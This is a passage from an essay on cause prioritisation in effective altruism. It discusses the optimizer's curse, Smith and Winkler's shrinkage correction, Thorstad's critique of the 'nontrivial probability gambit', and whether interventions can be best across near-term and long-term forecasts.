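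The curse favours the options people know least about. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator that ranks 30 projects, half "grounded" and half "speculative". The true values of both kinds have the same average and spread, but the errors in the estimates are four times as large for the speculative ones. The evaluator picks a speculative project 93% of the time, usually wrongly. It would save nearly twice as many lives if it ignored the speculative projects.

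A comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises the same worry about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers to poor people, because we know far more about the short-term benefits of cash.

The curse can produce agreement among people with very different forecasts. Suppose the foundation reviews dozens of programmes and picks one that appears to remove 1% of the risk. Advisers who put the risk at 1%, 5% and 50% can all support it. If the programme would remove only 0.1% of the risk, the adviser who put the risk at 1% should have preferred the nets. The advisers' agreement was no check on the estimate of the programme's effect, because they all relied on it.

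Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have guessed beforehand:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior guess

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, the prior guess is that a project achieves nothing. Errors have half the spread of true values for grounded projects and twice that spread for speculative ones, so w is 0.8 for grounded projects and 0.2 for speculative ones. A speculative project therefore has to look four times as good as a grounded one to rank equally with it. With this correction, the evaluator picks a grounded project 90% of the time and chooses correctly between the two kinds about 75% of the time.

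Applying those weights directly to catastrophic risk would be a mistake, because they assume that the true values of speculative projects vary no more than those of grounded ones. If the true values of speculative projects varied four times as much, w would be 0.8 for both kinds, and speculative projects would need no extra discount. The best work on catastrophic risk might well be thousands of times better than typical work, which would make high estimates more believable. But nobody has a record comparing what such work achieved with what people predicted, so nobody can measure either spread.

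Even GiveWell, which has much better data, doesn't formally correct for the curse, but relies on close scrutiny of its leading options. It also discounts some uncertain results. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for intestinal worms by 0.13, because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to a single experiment. Such scrutiny is harder when there are no experiments to examine.

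### From "you can't rule it out" to a reason to act

The foundation needed only a 4% chance that the pessimist was right. An advocate could try to justify that figure by saying that nobody can rule this out. Thorstad calls this kind of move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. Someone making it says that a doubtful claim deserves a non-negligible probability, without offering new evidence for it, and relies on the high stakes to make that probability enough.

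Thorstad's main objection, as in the dispute over the time of perils, is that anyone can name further possibilities, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Many detailed stories about the future exclude one another. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so most must be very unlikely. He concludes that a strong claim about the distant future should start with a tiny probability, and that its supporters need arguments to raise it.

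He also thinks that using the gambit repeatedly causes trouble for people who ignore probabilities below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore those below 5 in 10<sup>16</sup>. If a billion-dollar project has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, that chance is far above Monton's threshold. But if the project's value also depends on several doubtful claims about later centuries, the chance that it succeeds and all those claims are true could fall below the threshold.

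One of Thorstad's examples was an essay by Yetter-Chappell, who replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread it as an argument for a particular probability. Its point, he said, was that people shouldn't calculate as if the most credible model were certainly true. He also rejected Thorstad's view of who has to supply the arguments, because people start with different ideas about what is plausible and neither side can treat its own as the default. Thorstad answered that anyone worth talking to already understands how uncertainty works, and that it would be more useful to argue about the evidence.

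Another commenter, Mathers, wasn't sure that Thorstad was wrong about the probability, but thought the carols were a poor comparison because they are a far more specific possibility and hardly anyone wants them, whereas people generally want humanity to survive and may work to make it safer. A commenter called TFD objected to Yetter-Chappell that one large possible gain isn't enough to make an expected value large, because other possibilities may offset it. For example, a bell curve centred on zero includes some very high values, but its average is still zero.

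TFD's point applies to the foundation. If the pessimist is right, the programme saves 4 million lives in expectation, so a 5% chance of that is worth 200,000 lives. But perhaps nobody can rule out that the programme would backfire and raise the chance of catastrophe by one in 2,000. A 5% chance of that would mean 200,000 more expected deaths, which would cancel the gain. The foundation has to compare the evidence for each possibility, because the mere fact that both are possible doesn't favour either.

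Thorstad's criticism seems strongest against claims about the next million years. It is weaker against a forecast of catastrophe this century, because people have argued for that forecast in detail and many informed forecasters put the probability above 1%. Someone who gives the pessimist a 4% chance is using the gambit if they picked the number because it sounds modest, but not if they reached it by weighing those arguments.

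### When agreement should be expected

Lewis's argument is much weaker against the worth-doing version of the no-regret claim than against the best-option version. A project that comes first out of 100 by one standard will probably do well by a related one, though it is unlikely to come first again. Lewis himself thinks that activities that are best for one cause will probably be pretty good for others, and that people who work on different causes should broadly support one another. So it isn't suspicious to say that monitoring wastewater for new pathogens is worth its cost on every credible forecast. A project can be useful in every scenario without being the best choice in any of them, like the one in the timing example that did the same good whenever AI arrived.

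The best-option version is also easier to believe when there are few options. If a health ministry with a fixed budget for respirators has only two suppliers to choose from, one of them could easily be better on every forecast. A foundation that can spend its money on anything has far more options, so it is less likely that one of them is best on every forecast.

Very large stakes can produce agreement too, because they can push the break-even probability below almost everyone's forecast. People with different forecasts then have good reason to agree, provided they have good grounds for thinking the stakes are that large. But the optimizer's curse is a reason to distrust the largest estimates when they rest on the least evidence.

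Some critics think people in the effective altruism community have become too quick to dismiss agreement between near-term and long-term priorities. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* argues that it wouldn't be "surprising and suspicious" if the best work for the long-term future were also the best by more immediate standards, though it offers this as a thought experiment and doesn't try to show that the two are the same. Another complaint is that people can wrongly assume the best projects for the near and distant future hardly overlap.

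One critic calls Lewis's essay speculative and points to real projects that do well by several standards. Work against climate change often reduces air pollution, and meat grown without animals could help both animals and the climate. The usual reply is that these projects are good by both standards but not the best by both. Removing sulphur from diesel is a very good way to reduce air pollution but does little for the climate. Replacing coal with gas cuts air pollution about 15-fold but carbon emissions only about twofold. Someone developing meat substitutes would probably start with chicken to prevent animal suffering, but with beef to help the climate.

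The critic accepted that the best option for one purpose is unlikely to be the best for another, but argued that if good evidence shows a project is excellent by one standard and good by a second, it has a reasonable chance of being good by a third that nobody can measure. This argument is most helpful where direct estimates are little better than guesses, as they often are for catastrophic risk. It gives a funder a reason to consider projects that have already proved useful, such as early detection of ordinary outbreaks. But before choosing early detection over a project designed for much worse outbreaks, the funder would still need to estimate how likely such an outbreak is and what early detection would achieve in one.
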